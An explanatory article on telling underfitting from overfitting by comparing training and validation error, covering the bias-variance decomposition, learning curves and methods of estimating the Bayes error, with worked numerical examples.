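# Diagnosing underfitting and overfitting from training and validation error

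## What are training error, validation error, bias and variance?

Underfitting and overfitting are two ways a statistical or machine learning model can predict badly. A model underfits when it is too rigid to capture the pattern in the data, such as when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship. It overfits when it fits random quirks in the examples used to build it, and so does worse on new ones. They need different and often opposite remedies, but a bad score on new data doesn't show which problem the model has. The usual way to tell is to compare the model's error on the examples used to build it with its error on examples set aside. Bias and variance are the statistical ideas behind that comparison.

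### Fitting a model

Here, a model is a rule with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into a prediction. A simple model for predicting the price of a house from its floor area is price = a + b × area, which has two parameters, a and b. Fitting the model means collecting houses with known prices, choosing a loss (a score for how wrong a single prediction is), and having a computer search for the values of a and b that minimize the average loss on those houses. For numerical outputs, the usual loss is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the actual and predicted values. In classification, where the output is a category, people usually measure the share of examples the model gets wrong. Fitting a large neural network is the same kind of search, but over billions of parameters.

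Training error is the average loss on the examples used to fit the model. The goal is a low average loss on new examples from the same source, and training error is a poor guide to that because fitting chooses the parameters to make it small. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives an example. Suppose the right answer is "+1" for every input, but a random 10% of the labels in the data are wrong. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. Each training example is its own closest neighbour, so the training error is zero. On a new example, the copied label and the example's own label each have a 10% chance of being wrong, so they disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Always answering "+1" would give an error of 10%. The nearest-neighbour classifier's error stays at about 18% however large the training set is.

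### Splitting the data

In *Supervised Classification* (2017), Loog calls it "a major mistake", and one that practitioners still make, to fit a classifier on all the available data and then estimate its error on the same data. Holding some examples back from training avoids this. Because the model is fixed before it is tested on them, its average error on these examples is an unbiased estimate of its true error, and the estimate becomes more precise with more examples. For a classifier with true error rate e and N held-out examples, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(e(1 − e)/N). If the true error rate is 10%, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.3 points with 10,000.

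One held-out set is rarely enough, because fitting is only part of building a model. Developers also have to choose the model's form, size, inputs and training time, and the natural way to choose is to try several versions and keep the one with the lowest held-out error. The validation error, or dev error, is the average error on the held-out examples used to guide development. The gap is the validation error minus the training error.

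Repeatedly choosing models by validation error gradually makes it underestimate the true error, just as fitting does to training error. If twenty models each have a true error rate of 10% and make independent mistakes, the lowest error among them on 100 validation examples will typically be about 5%, half that model's true error rate. The standard practice is therefore to split the data into a training set for fitting, a validation set for choosing, and a test set that nobody uses until the choices are final. However, *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, acknowledges that people seldom discard a test set after one use, and that the accuracies reported in the book are really validation accuracies.

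Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples for training, and with only a few hundred in all, both sets may be too small. K-fold cross-validation is a common way around this. It divides the data into K parts and fits the model K times, each time leaving out a different part and measuring the error on it, then averages the K errors. All of these methods rely on the examples being independent and on the held-out examples coming from the same source as the training examples and future ones.

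### The squared-error decomposition

A high validation error can have several causes. For squared error there is an exact way to separate them. Take one fixed input x, and suppose that the output there is

y = f(x) + ε

where f(x) is the true value and ε is noise, a random disturbance with average zero and variance σ² that nobody can predict from x. Now imagine running the whole project over and over. Each time one draws a fresh training set of the same size, fits the same kind of model to it, and writes down the prediction at x. Call that prediction p. It changes from one training set to the next; call its average over all training sets m. The bias is the distance from m to the true value f(x), and the variance is the average of (p − m)², a measure of how much the prediction moves about. The claim is that

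E[(y − p)²] = σ² + (f(x) − m)² + E[(p − m)²]

or, in words, expected error = noise variance + squared bias + variance. The symbol E stands for an average over training sets and over the noise in the new example.

The proof takes a few lines. Split the error into three pieces:

y − p = ε + (f(x) − m) + (m − p)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each piece, plus twice the product of each pair. The products all average to zero:

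- ε times (f(x) − m): the second factor is a constant, and ε averages to zero.
- (f(x) − m) times (m − p): the first factor is a constant, and m − p averages to zero because m is the average of p.
- ε times (m − p): both factors average to zero, and they are independent, since the noise in a new example had no influence on the training set.

Only the three squares are left, and they are the three terms of the formula.

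The last of those products also explains why training error is, on average, lower than the error the same model would have on fresh observations at the same inputs. Fitting pulls the prediction towards y, including its noise, so ε and p tend to rise and fall together on training examples. The product ε × (m − p) therefore averages less than zero, which lowers the measured error.

For example, suppose the true value at some input is 10, the noise variance is 1, and there are only five possible training sets, all equally likely.

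| Training set | Prediction | Squared distance from the average prediction (8) | Squared distance from the true value (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The average prediction is 2 below the true value, so the squared bias is 4. The variance is 0.4, and the expected error is 1 + 4 + 0.4 = 5.4. The last column can be used to check this. The mean squared difference between the predictions and the true value is 4.4, which equals 4 + 0.4, and the noise adds the remaining 1. Almost all of the reducible error here is bias. Making all five predictions equal to 8 would reduce the expected error by only 0.4, while raising each prediction by 2 would reduce it by 4.

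Averaging each term over the inputs describes the model as a whole rather than at one input. The averaged noise term is the irreducible error, which would remain even for the best possible predictor given the available inputs. The other two terms are hard to estimate in practice, because a practitioner normally has only one training set, and so one row of the table, and does not know that the true value is 10. Someone with the third training set would see a prediction of 9 and could not tell that it was a lucky draw. Training and validation error are attractive because anyone can compute them from a single split of the data.

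The simple sum of bias and variance terms is also specific to squared error. There are several competing versions for classification, and according to the lecture notes for CS229, Stanford's machine learning course, there is no agreement on which is right or most useful. People still use "bias" and "variance" for classifiers, with the same intuitive meaning.

### Underfitting and overfitting

Stanford CS229 illustrates high bias and high variance by fitting a straight line, a quadratic and a fifth-degree polynomial to data scattered around a quadratic curve. The straight line has high bias. It does badly on both the training examples and new ones, and would still do badly with unlimited or noise-free data, because it can't bend to follow the curve. The fifth-degree polynomial passes through every training point, so its training error is zero, but it does badly on new examples. Fitting it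 to three different training sets from the same source gives three quite different curves, which is high variance. On a very large training set, the same polynomial comes close to the true curve, since every quadratic is also a fifth-degree polynomial with some coefficients equal to zero. On the small training set, the quadratic is the best of the three models.

The models differ in capacity, the range of patterns they can fit. Capacity depends on a model's form and size and on how it is trained. A model underfits when its training error is well above the irreducible error. Its validation error is then also high, but often not much higher than its training error. A model overfits when its training error is low but its validation error is much higher. In textbook cases, underfitting is mainly due to bias and overfitting to variance. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng uses the terms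 more loosely, with "bias" meaning the training error itself and "variance" meaning the gap between training and validation error.

A model can have almost no gap between its training and validation error and still be useless, for example if it ignores its input and always predicts the same number. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the best deep learning models often do far better on their training data than on held-out data, so a large gap isn't always a fault. The gap matters only to the extent that closing it would lower the held-out error.

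### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

There is a second way to divide up the error, which compares particular models instead of averaging predictions. In the form that Bottou and Bousquet gave it in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, it involves four of them. The first is the best possible predictor. The second is the best model in the class, meaning the best that any setting of the parameters could achieve on new data. The third is the exact fit, the model in the class with the lowest training error. The last is the model that the computer returned, which may fall short of the exact fit because somebody stopped the search early. Writing R for a model's expected error on new examples:

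- Approximation error = R(best in the class) − R(best possible). The class does not contain a good enough model.
- Estimation error = R(exact fit) − R(best in the class). With finite data, the model that looked best on the training set was not the best one.
- Optimisation error = R(returned model) − R(exact fit). Training stopped short of the best fit.

The three terms sum to R(returned model) − R(best possible), which is all of the reducible error, because the intermediate terms cancel. Bottou and Bousquet also average each term over training sets. Suppose the four models have error rates of 2%, 5%, 9% and 10%. Then the approximation error is 3 points, the estimation error is 4 and the optimisation error is 1. Unlike the first decomposition, this one works for any loss, including classification losses.

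The first two terms can never be negative, but the third can, because a model whose training stops short of the exact fit may do better on new data than the exact fit would. This is why stopping early can remedy overfitting.

A larger class of models lowers the approximation error and usually raises the estimation error, while more examples lower the estimation error. A less thorough search generally raises the optimisation error but saves computing time. When data are scarce and computing is plentiful, the search can continue until the optimisation error is negligible, leaving only the tradeoff between approximation and estimation error. When computing time is the limit, a less thorough search can lead to a lower error on new data because it leaves time to process more examples. Of the four gradient-based algorithms Bottou and Bousquet analysed, the two that update the parameters after each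 example were the worst at minimising training error but the best at reaching a low error on new data in a given time.

Approximation error is not the same quantity as bias, nor is estimation error the same as variance, but each pair is similar enough that many writers treat the two terms as synonyms.

### Where the vocabulary came from

The idea that bias and variance trade off is older than machine learning as a field. The statistician Ulf Grenander described it as a kind of "uncertainty principle" in the early 1950s, and by 1990 it was in a statistics textbook by Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani. The terms "approximation" and "estimation" belong to statistical learning theory, which began in Russia in the 1960s.

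Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) brought bias and variance into machine learning with *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They derived the decomposition much as above and measured both terms for nearest-neighbour methods, kernel regression (which averages nearby examples, giving the closest the most weight) and small neural networks. They summarised the tradeoff as "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". They argued that a machine flexible enough to learn almost anything would need impractically large training sets, so the main challenge was to build the right biases into it. They concluded that the neural networks of the day were largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception.

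The decomposition is an identity that holds for any model. It does not imply that variance must rise when bias falls, or the reverse, because their total can fall. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019), a master's thesis, makes this point and re-examines the measurements that Geman and colleagues published in 1992. Those measurements show a clear trade-off for nearest neighbours and kernel regression. For neural networks recognising handwritten digits, however, the variance rises at first and then declines over roughly the last two thirds of the range of network sizes. Geman and colleagues had noticed the decline and attributed it to convergence problems and perhaps to their decision to stop training early.

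## How do the two errors show underfitting or overfitting?

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a handbook for teams building products, gives a procedure for using the training and validation errors to choose what to try next. Its running example is a start-up whose app has to recognise photographs of cats. The classifier makes too many mistakes, and the team could collect more pictures, train for longer, enlarge the neural network, shrink it or add regularisation. Some of these changes are opposites, and a bad choice can waste months.

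### Reading one pair of errors

Ng splits the validation error by subtraction. Write T for the training error, V for the validation error and B for the irreducible error. Then

V = B + (T − B) + (V − T)

Ng calls T − B the avoidable bias, a term that *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) credits him with coining. It is how far the model's error on the training examples exceeds the best possible error. V − T is the gap, which Ng calls the variance. The equation holds for any three numbers because T and B cancel, so the diagnosis depends on how the two differences are interpreted. A large T − B suggests underfitting, and a large V − T suggests overfitting.

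People recognise a cat almost every time, so Ng assumes the irreducible error in the cat example is about zero. The handbook works through four possible results.

| Training error | Validation error | Avoidable bias | Gap | Ng's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 1 point | 10 points | High variance (overfitting) |
| 15% | 16% | 15 points | 1 point | High bias (underfitting) |
| 15% | 30% | 15 points | 15 points | High bias and high variance |
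| 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | Low bias and low variance |

With a training error of 1% and a validation error of 11%, the classifier gets nearly every training picture right but fails on about one new picture in nine. At 15% and 16%, the gap is small only because the classifier does nearly as badly on the training pictures as on new ones. If the team is aiming for 5%, Ng advises reducing the training error before considering more data, since a model that gets 15% of its training pictures wrong is unlikely to get only 5% of new ones wrong.

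With 15% training error and 30% validation error, the classifier is underfitting and overfitting at once, which Ng says makes the two terms hard to apply. This could happen if the model were too simple for some kinds of picture and too sensitive to the training examples for others. The gap between the two errors matters in percentage points, not as a ratio. The last pair, 0.5% and 1%, has the same two-to-one ratio of validation to training error, and Ng congratulates the team on it.

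A different irreducible error can change the diagnosis even when both measured errors stay the same. Ng's example is a speech recogniser for audio clips, 14% of which are so noisy or garbled that even a person can't make out the words. Suppose it has a training error of 15% and a validation error of 30%. In the cat example, those errors meant two large problems. Here the avoidable bias is only 1 point, so fitting the training clips better would gain very little, and the 15-point gap between the two errors is the problem to work on. If the errors were 15% and 16%, the speech recogniser would be nearly finished, because its validation error would be only 2 points above the lowest anyone could reach. The diagnosis depends on the 14% figure, and such figures are hard to get for tasks that people do badly, such as choosing which film to recommend.

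Avoidable bias can also be negative. Suppose the speech recogniser had a training error of 8% and a validation error of 20%. No predictor can average below the irreducible error on new clips, so either the 14% estimate of that error is too high or the model has memorised training clips that nobody could understand. Ng treats a negative value as a sign of overfitting. Although the gap is 12 points, the validation error can fall by only 6 points before it reaches 14%.

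Ng warns in the handbook's notes that statisticians define bias and variance differently, and that what he calls bias should strictly be called "error we attribute to bias". He counts irreducible error as the unavoidable part of the bias, whereas the squared-error decomposition treats it as a separate term. He also describes bias as roughly the training error on a very large training set. The size matters because training error is usually lower on a small set. Ng argues that these informal definitions are good enough for deciding what to work on.

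Measuring a small gap also requires a large validation set. With 100 pictures, chance can easily move a validation error of 16% by 3 or 4 points, so when the measured gap is 1 point, the true gap could be 5 points or zero. Ng describes validation sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples as common.

### Making a learning curve

A learning curve plots the errors at several training set sizes, whereas a single pair of errors describes the model at only one. With 1,000 training examples, Ng would train separate copies of the model on 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000, and plot each copy's validation error against the number of examples. A second curve shows each copy's error on the examples it was trained on. Ng also draws a horizontal line at the desired error rate, which may be the human error rate, the level that would satisfy users, or a guess from experience about what the team could reach in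 the next few months.

Many people, especially those who work with neural networks, use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training time. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call that a training curve to distinguish it from a plot of error against the number of training examples. As Mohr and van Rijn (2022) point out in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, the number of examples in a training curve is fixed. A training curve therefore indicates how much a model can learn from the data it already has, while a plot against the number of examples indicates what more data might add. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, proposed using such plots to predict how well a classifier would suit a task, which saves the computation needed to train poor candidates on the whole database.

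The ideal learning curve is an average. In the notation of Viering and Loog, its height at n examples is

E[R(A(Sₙ))]

where Sₙ is a random training set of n examples, A(Sₙ) is the model that the learning algorithm A produces from it, R is that model's expected error on new examples, and E averages over all the training sets of that size. One training run gives a single draw from this average, and with few examples the draw can be far off.

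Ng illustrates the problem with a training set of 100 examples, 80 negative and 20 positive. A random subset of ten has about a one in ten chance of containing no positives, and a classifier trained on it can't learn to recognize them. One solution is to train separate models on three to ten different random subsets of ten, each drawn from the full hundred, and plot their average training and validation errors. Another is to give every subset of ten the same proportions as the full set, with two positives and eight negatives. Ng would use these methods only if a first plot were too noisy to read, and thinks they probably won't be needed for a training set of over 10,000 examples with reasonably balanced classes.

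Repeated subsamples reduce noise most at the left of the curve, where the training sets are small. Two random subsets of ten examples from a hundred share one example on average, so they are almost separate training sets. Two subsets of ninety share at least eighty, and there is only one subset of a hundred, so the right-hand end of the curve stays nearly as noisy as a single run. That end matters most for guessing what more data would do. Redrawing the split between training and validation data as well helps somewhat. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) averaged results over five outer and five inner splits in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves from 265 datasets.

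Viering and Loog also recommend choosing a model's settings again at each training set size, because the best value of a setting, such as a penalty on large weights, can depend strongly on the number of examples. If the team tunes the penalty once on the full training set, the models trained on small subsets will do worse than they need to. The curve will then look too steep, and more data will seem more helpful than it is.

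The choice of training-set sizes affects how much training the plot requires and how it looks. Every point requires a complete training run. If each run goes through its data once, training on 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 examples means processing 55,000 examples, while Ng's schedule of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000 needs 23,000. On a linear axis from 0 to 10,000, the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 takes up a tenth of the width and the doubling from 5,000 to 10,000 takes up half, so an error that falls by the same amount with every doubling will appear to level off. Viering and Loog suggest a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling the same width.

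### Reading a learning curve

As the training set grows, validation error usually falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. However, Yan and colleagues found statistically significant departures from this shape in about 14% of their curves. Training error usually rises. Ng explains that a model can easily memorise two pictures, even if both have the wrong label, but a perfect fit is harder with 100 pictures, a few of them blurry or mislabelled, and harder still with 10,000.

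A model that predicts the average training-set price for every house shows both movements exactly. If house prices have variance 100, in some unit, and the training set has n houses, the expected squared error is 100 × (1 − 1/n) on the training houses and 100 × (1 + 1/n) on new ones.

| Houses in the training set | Expected training error | Expected error on new houses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
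| 10 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| 100 | 99 | 101 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 100.1 | 0.2 |

This is the high-bias shape, in which the two curves approach each other and flatten out at an error that is too high. If a predictor that used floor area and location could reach an error of 20, this model's error would remain about 80 above that, whether it was trained on a thousand houses or a million. A single pair of errors can mislead, because the gap between them depends on the number of examples as well as on the model. In the first row, with only two houses, even this extremely rigid model has a huge gap.

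When a model has high variance, training error is low and validation error is much higher, but validation error is still falling at the largest training set size. If both curves continue in the same direction, the gap between them will narrow, and validation error could fall substantially. When a model has both high bias and high variance, training error is well above the desired level and validation error is well above training error. More data may narrow the gap, but the team also has to fit the training set better.

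scikit-learn's *Validation curves*, a page in the documentation of a widely used Python library, contrasts two classifiers in this way. For naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the inputs as unrelated to one another within each class, the training and validation results converge on a poor value, so more data probably won't help much. For a support vector machine, a more flexible method in this example, the training result is much better than the validation result when data are scarce, and more examples will most likely help. The library plots scores, where higher is better, so its curves are upside down compared with Ng's and the training curve is on top.

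It can be hard to tell by eye whether a validation curve has flattened. Mohr and van Rijn describe a more explicit test, which looks for the smallest training set at which multiplying the data by a chosen factor, such as 2, would improve the error by less than a chosen amount, such as 1 percentage point. If the error fell from 12.0% at 5,000 examples to 11.6% at 10,000, the curve had flattened by 5,000 under this test. But they note that a curve can stay almost level for a while and then fall again. A flat validation curve alone is therefore weak evidence that more data wouldn't help.

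### When training error is already above the target

Ng has a stronger argument, which doesn't require anyone to guess where the validation curve is going. Suppose the target is 5% and the training error, using all the available data, is 15%. The argument has two premises:

- Training error does not fall as the training set grows.
- Validation error stays above training error.

If both hold, the training error will be at least 15% with any larger training set and the validation error will be even higher, so more data alone cannot bring either error down to 5%.

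Ng begins by saying one can be "absolutely sure" of this, but then says only that validation error is "usually" above training error, and ends with "almost no way". The weaker wording is right for real training runs. In an idealised case, however, both premises are provable on average. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) proved the necessary results in *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs*, while studying decisions under uncertainty, such as where a freight company should position its trucks before it knows the day's orders, when the planner has only a sample of possible days. Fitting a model is the same problem, with parameters in place of truck positions, training examples in place of days and loss in place of cost.

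If training always finds the parameters with the lowest possible training error, that error doesn't fall on average as examples are added. Leaving out each of n + 1 examples in turn gives n + 1 overlapping sets of n examples. For any given parameters, the average loss on all n + 1 examples equals the average of the losses on the smaller sets, because each example appears in the same number of them. But the loss on each smaller set can't be lower than that set's own lowest training error. So the lowest training error on n + 1 examples is at least as high as the average of the lowest training errors on the smaller sets. Averaged over random draws of the data, training error is therefore at least as high with n + 1 examples as with n.

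For the other premise, let c be the error on new examples of the best model in the class. This model doesn't depend on the training set, so its average loss on the training examples is also c in expectation. The exact fit has a training error at least as low, since the best model was among the candidates in the search. On new examples, the exact fit can't do better than c, because nothing in the class can. Putting this together:

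expected training error ≤ c ≤ expected validation error

The left-hand side rises or stays level as data are added, but never passes c. The right-hand side never drops below c. (The validation error here has to come from examples that nobody used to choose the model.)

In the cat example with 15% training error and 16% validation error, the best model in the class has an error c of roughly 15% to 16%, so even unlimited data would lower the validation error by about one point at most. At 15% and 30%, more data might lower it by up to 15 points, to 15%. At 1% and 11%, c could be anywhere between the two, so a target of 5% may or may not be within reach. In each case, the gap between the two errors is an upper limit on how much more data can help with this class of models, and the actual improvement may be smaller.

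The proof applies to averages, not individual runs, and only when fitting minimises the same error that is measured. Ng's percentages count misclassified pictures, but most classifiers minimise a smoother loss, and large neural networks seldom reach an exact minimum, so the limits are only approximate in these cases. The premises can also fail completely. For example, a language model trained on each text only once need not have lower training error than validation error.

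The proof doesn't require validation error to fall as the training set grows. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, proved that for several standard models, even when fitted exactly, the expected error on new examples can rise when one training example is added. Ng's negative conclusion still holds, since a rise moves validation error further from the target. But the result weakens the positive conclusion, that a wide gap will close if the team collects enough data. A wide gap is therefore weaker evidence for collecting data than high training error is against it.

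### What a diagnosis saves

Ng, in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of slides for a Stanford class, applies the diagnosis to a spam filter. The filter looks for 100 chosen words and combines them using logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, with a penalty on large weights. Its error on held-out emails is 20%, which is too high. Ng lists eight things the team might try and matches each to the fault it would fix:

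| Possible change | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Collect more emails; use fewer words | High variance |
| Use more words; add information from email headers | High bias |
| Run the search for longer; use a different search method | The search has not found the best parameters |
| Change the strength of the penalty; switch to a support vector machine | The search is optimising the wrong quantity |

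Without a diagnosis, Ng says, it is largely a matter of luck whether the team picks the right fix. If the filter's training error is 19%, the filter is failing on emails it was trained on, so collecting more of them is very unlikely to help. If the training error is 2%, adding more words is the wrong place to start. In Stanford's *MachineLearning Lecture11*, Ng tells students that companies in Silicon Valley often spend three or six months gathering data that could not have helped. This is one experienced person's impression, not a survey result, but calculating an existing model's training error takes far less work than that, just one pass through data the team already has. Ng also says that he finds the slope of the held-out curve hard to judge, and that he most often checks whether the two errors are close together or far apart.

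A high training error may mean that the model is too rigid, or that the search hasn't found a much better fit that the model is capable of. Bottou and Bousquet call the second problem optimisation error. Ng has another test to tell the two apart, again using spam. Logistic regression now gets 2% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail wrong, which loses too many real messages. A support vector machine gets 10% of spam wrong but an acceptable 0.01% of legitimate mail. The team would still prefer logistic regression because it needs less computation.

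Logistic regression and the support vector machine are both linear classifiers with the same kind of parameters, so the team can use the support vector machine's parameters to calculate J, the quantity that logistic regression tries to maximise. If J is higher with those parameters than with logistic regression's own, the search failed to find the maximum, and running it for longer or changing the search method may help. If J is no higher, the search is not the problem. The support vector machine filters better without a higher J, so J is a poor measure of what the team wants, and the team should change the penalty or maximise something else.

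## How low can the error go?

A training error of 15% may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on the irreducible error, which is the lowest error anyone could reach. Ng's cat classifier and speech recogniser both had 15% training error and 16% validation error. The cat classifier was badly underfitted, but the speech recogniser had little room to improve because nobody can make out 14% of the speech clips. Splitting the data into training and validation sets doesn't reveal the irreducible error, and every method of estimating it can go wrong.

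### The Bayes error

In classification, the irreducible error goes by the name of the Bayes error. It is the error rate of a predictor that knows the true probability of every class for every input and always picks the likeliest. Writing p(c | x) for the probability that an example with input x belongs to class c,

Bayes error = E[1 − max p(c | x)]

where max is the largest of the class probabilities at x, and E averages over the inputs. With only two classes, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, this becomes E[min(p, 1 − p)].

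Suppose a spam filter's only input is whether an email contains a link, and half of all emails contain one. Spam makes up 90% of the emails with a link and 30% of those without. The best possible filter marks every email with a link as spam and lets the rest through. It misclassifies 10% of the emails with a link and 30% of the rest, so the Bayes error is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. Training on more emails would give better estimates of these percentages but would not lower the Bayes error.

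A new input can lower the Bayes error. Suppose the filter can also check whether the sender is in the user's address book. Half of the emails without a link come from known senders, and all of these are legitimate. Of the other half, 40% are legitimate. The best filter now marks emails from unknown senders as spam even without a link. Its error on emails without a link falls from 30% to 20%, and the Bayes error falls from 20% to 15%.

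An extra input can't raise the Bayes error, since the best predictor could ignore it, but it may not lower the error either. If 90% of the link-free emails from known senders were legitimate, and 50% of those from unknown senders, no filter could do better than letting them all through, which would still give a 30% error. The address book would be informative, but it wouldn't change the best answer for any email. Mohr and van Rijn recommend looking for new inputs instead of new examples once a model's performance is close to the limit set by the noise in the data.

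### Human performance

Human error is often the best available guide to the Bayes error. Ng gives the example of diagnosing patients from X-rays, where an untrained person gets 15% wrong, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team of doctors who discuss each image 2%. Ng would use 2% as the estimate. The Bayes error can't be higher than an error rate that somebody has achieved, so the other three figures are too high, but it could be lower than 2%.

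The choice of benchmark can reverse the diagnosis. Suppose a model has a training error of 6% and a validation error of 8%, a gap of 2 points. If the benchmark is the experienced doctor, the avoidable bias is 1 point, so overfitting looks like the bigger problem. If the benchmark is the team, the avoidable bias is at least 4 points, so underfitting looks like the bigger problem. Ng says the choice of doctor hardly matters for a model with a 40% error.

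The comparison is fair only if the people and the model have the same inputs. A doctor who has also read the patient's notes might have a lower error than any predictor could achieve from the X-ray alone.

Human error stops being a useful estimate of the Bayes error once a model does better. In another of Ng's examples, people get 10% of a set of noisy audio clips wrong and the system gets 8% wrong. The Bayes error is then at most 8%, but nobody knows how much lower. Ng suggests looking for a subset where people still do better, such as very fast speech. If one exists, a system that matched people on that subset and stayed as accurate on the rest would get less than 8% wrong, so there is room for improvement. Machines already predict film ratings and delivery times better than people do. There may be no such subset for these tasks, and Ng says progress is usually slower.

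### Disagreement between annotators

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error for two classes without using a model. Their method needs a soft label for each example, which is the probability that it belongs to the first class. They take the smaller of the two class probabilities for each example and average these values over the sample. The Bayes error is the same average over the whole population. If the soft labels are exact, 10,000 of them give an estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error at least 95% of the time.

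Exact soft labels are almost never available, so people usually ask several annotators to label each example and use the share of votes for each class instead. With too few votes, the estimated Bayes error is too low. With one vote per example, every share is 0 or 1 and the estimate is always zero. In the first spam example, suppose three people label each email, and each label is an independent draw from the true probabilities. They will split two to one on 27% of the emails with a link and 63% of those without, or 45% overall. Each split adds a third to the sum and each unanimous vote adds nothing, so the estimate averages 15% when the true Bayes error is 20%.

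Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that this bias is never upward. They also showed that, as votes are added, it shrinks quickly for clear-cut examples but much more slowly for those near 50–50.

Even two labels per example are enough to estimate a rough range for the Bayes error. If the labels are independent draws, the Bayes error is between half their disagreement rate and the full rate. In the spam example they disagree 30% of the time, so the Bayes error is between 15% and 30%. A nearest-neighbour classifier with a very large training set gives the same range, because it is wrong about as often as two independent labels disagree. Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that the classifier's error in the limit is at most twice the Bayes error, as *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability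 of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) recounts.

A more serious problem is that the annotators may be doing a different task from the model. Ishida and colleagues tested their method on a version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, in which about 50 people had labelled each test image. They split the ten classes into two groups, in four different ways. Each time, the Vision Transformer, an image model, had a test error below the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible.

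Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test set, but the model's error was also below the estimated Bayes error on a fresh set of similar images. The more likely explanation was how people had made the labels. The creators of CIFAR-10 had searched the web for each class by name, shrunk the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, and then had people remove the mistakes. The 50 later annotators saw only the shrunken pictures, without the search terms, and were less sure. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against labels drawn from those annotators' votes, its error equaled or slightly exceeded the estimated Bayes error.

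Ushio and colleagues correct for this kind of mismatch by using one original label per image to adjust the vote shares. Their preferred method ranks the images by vote share, then finds the probabilities that best fit the original labels while keeping that ranking. It gave much more plausible estimates on CIFAR-10, but it relies on the votes ranking the images correctly. Probabilities can be right on average and still give the wrong estimate. For example, if two equally common classes are perfectly distinguishable, the Bayes error is zero, but giving every example a probability of 0.5 would be right on average and lead to an estimate of 50%.

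Teams that replace human annotators with AI models risk the opposite problem, labels that agree too much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often AI judges made the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. Together, six frontier models provided about as much information as two independent judges. If such models all give an ambiguous example the same wrong label, the method treats that label as certain, and the estimated Bayes error is too low.

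### Extrapolating from training and test errors

The third approach is to average the training and test errors. When a model of fixed capacity has enough training data, these errors lie on opposite sides of the same limit, at roughly the same distance from it, so their average estimates the error the model would have with unlimited data. The estimate is exact in expectation in the earlier example of predicting every house price by the training-set average, where the two expected errors average 100 at every training set size.

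The limit of 100 applies only to one very rigid model, and a better model could reach 20. In *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality*, Cortes, Jackel and Chiang therefore repeat the calculation with models of increasing capacity until the average stops falling. They tried this on records from AT&T's long-distance network, using 21 days of four kinds of error counts to predict whether a connection would have serious trouble in the following week. Always predicting "no trouble" would be wrong for 33% of the 16,325 examples.

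Cortes and colleagues' best neural network had a test error of 29%. Larger networks had lower training errors and higher test errors, and the average of the two levelled off at about 24%. A second type of classifier gave 25%. They concluded that no classifier could get much below 25% with these records, however much data it had. AT&T had not collected the records for this purpose, and installing more monitoring equipment was impossible.

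I would trust the 25% less than the agreement between the two classifiers suggests.

The average levelled off while the training error was still falling and the test error was rising, so the two changes may have cancelled out. The method also fails once a model can fit its training data exactly. A network with a training error of zero and a test error of 8% would give an estimate of 4%, whatever the true Bayes error was. In their patent on the technique, *Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*, Cortes and Jackel require a training set large enough to keep the training error above zero. They double the capacity at each step and stop when the average changes by less than about 5% to 10% of its value. They acknowledge that the average can level off and then fall again, but consider this rare.

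Another option is to fit a formula to the learning curve, such as

error = b + a / n^α

where n is the number of training examples and b is the error that would remain with unlimited data. (Formulas for the loss of language models often include a similar constant.) *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) notes that measured errors vary a lot when n is small, which can throw the fit off badly. Suppose the validation error is 30% with 1,000 examples, 22% with 2,000 and 18% with 4,000. The formula then gives b = 14%. If the last measurement had been 17%, b would be about 9%, and if it had been 19%, b would be about 17%. With 1,500 validation examples, chance alone often moves an error by a point. And b is still only the limit for that type of model, which may be well above the Bayes error.

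### Wrong labels

All of these estimates depend on the labels being right. Suppose the true Bayes error for the X-rays is 2%, but 5% of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. Even the best possible predictor will disagree with the labels 6.8% of the time. A model with a training error of 7% would seem to have 5 points of avoidable bias, when it actually has only 0.2.

Label errors matter most when models are good. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested models on choosing which dictionary sense of a word fits a sentence. They scored the same GPT-5.5 answers against the original labels and two successive corrections. The model's error was 14.6% with the original labels, 8.2% after the first correction and 4.4% after the second, so about 70% of its apparent error had come from the labels.

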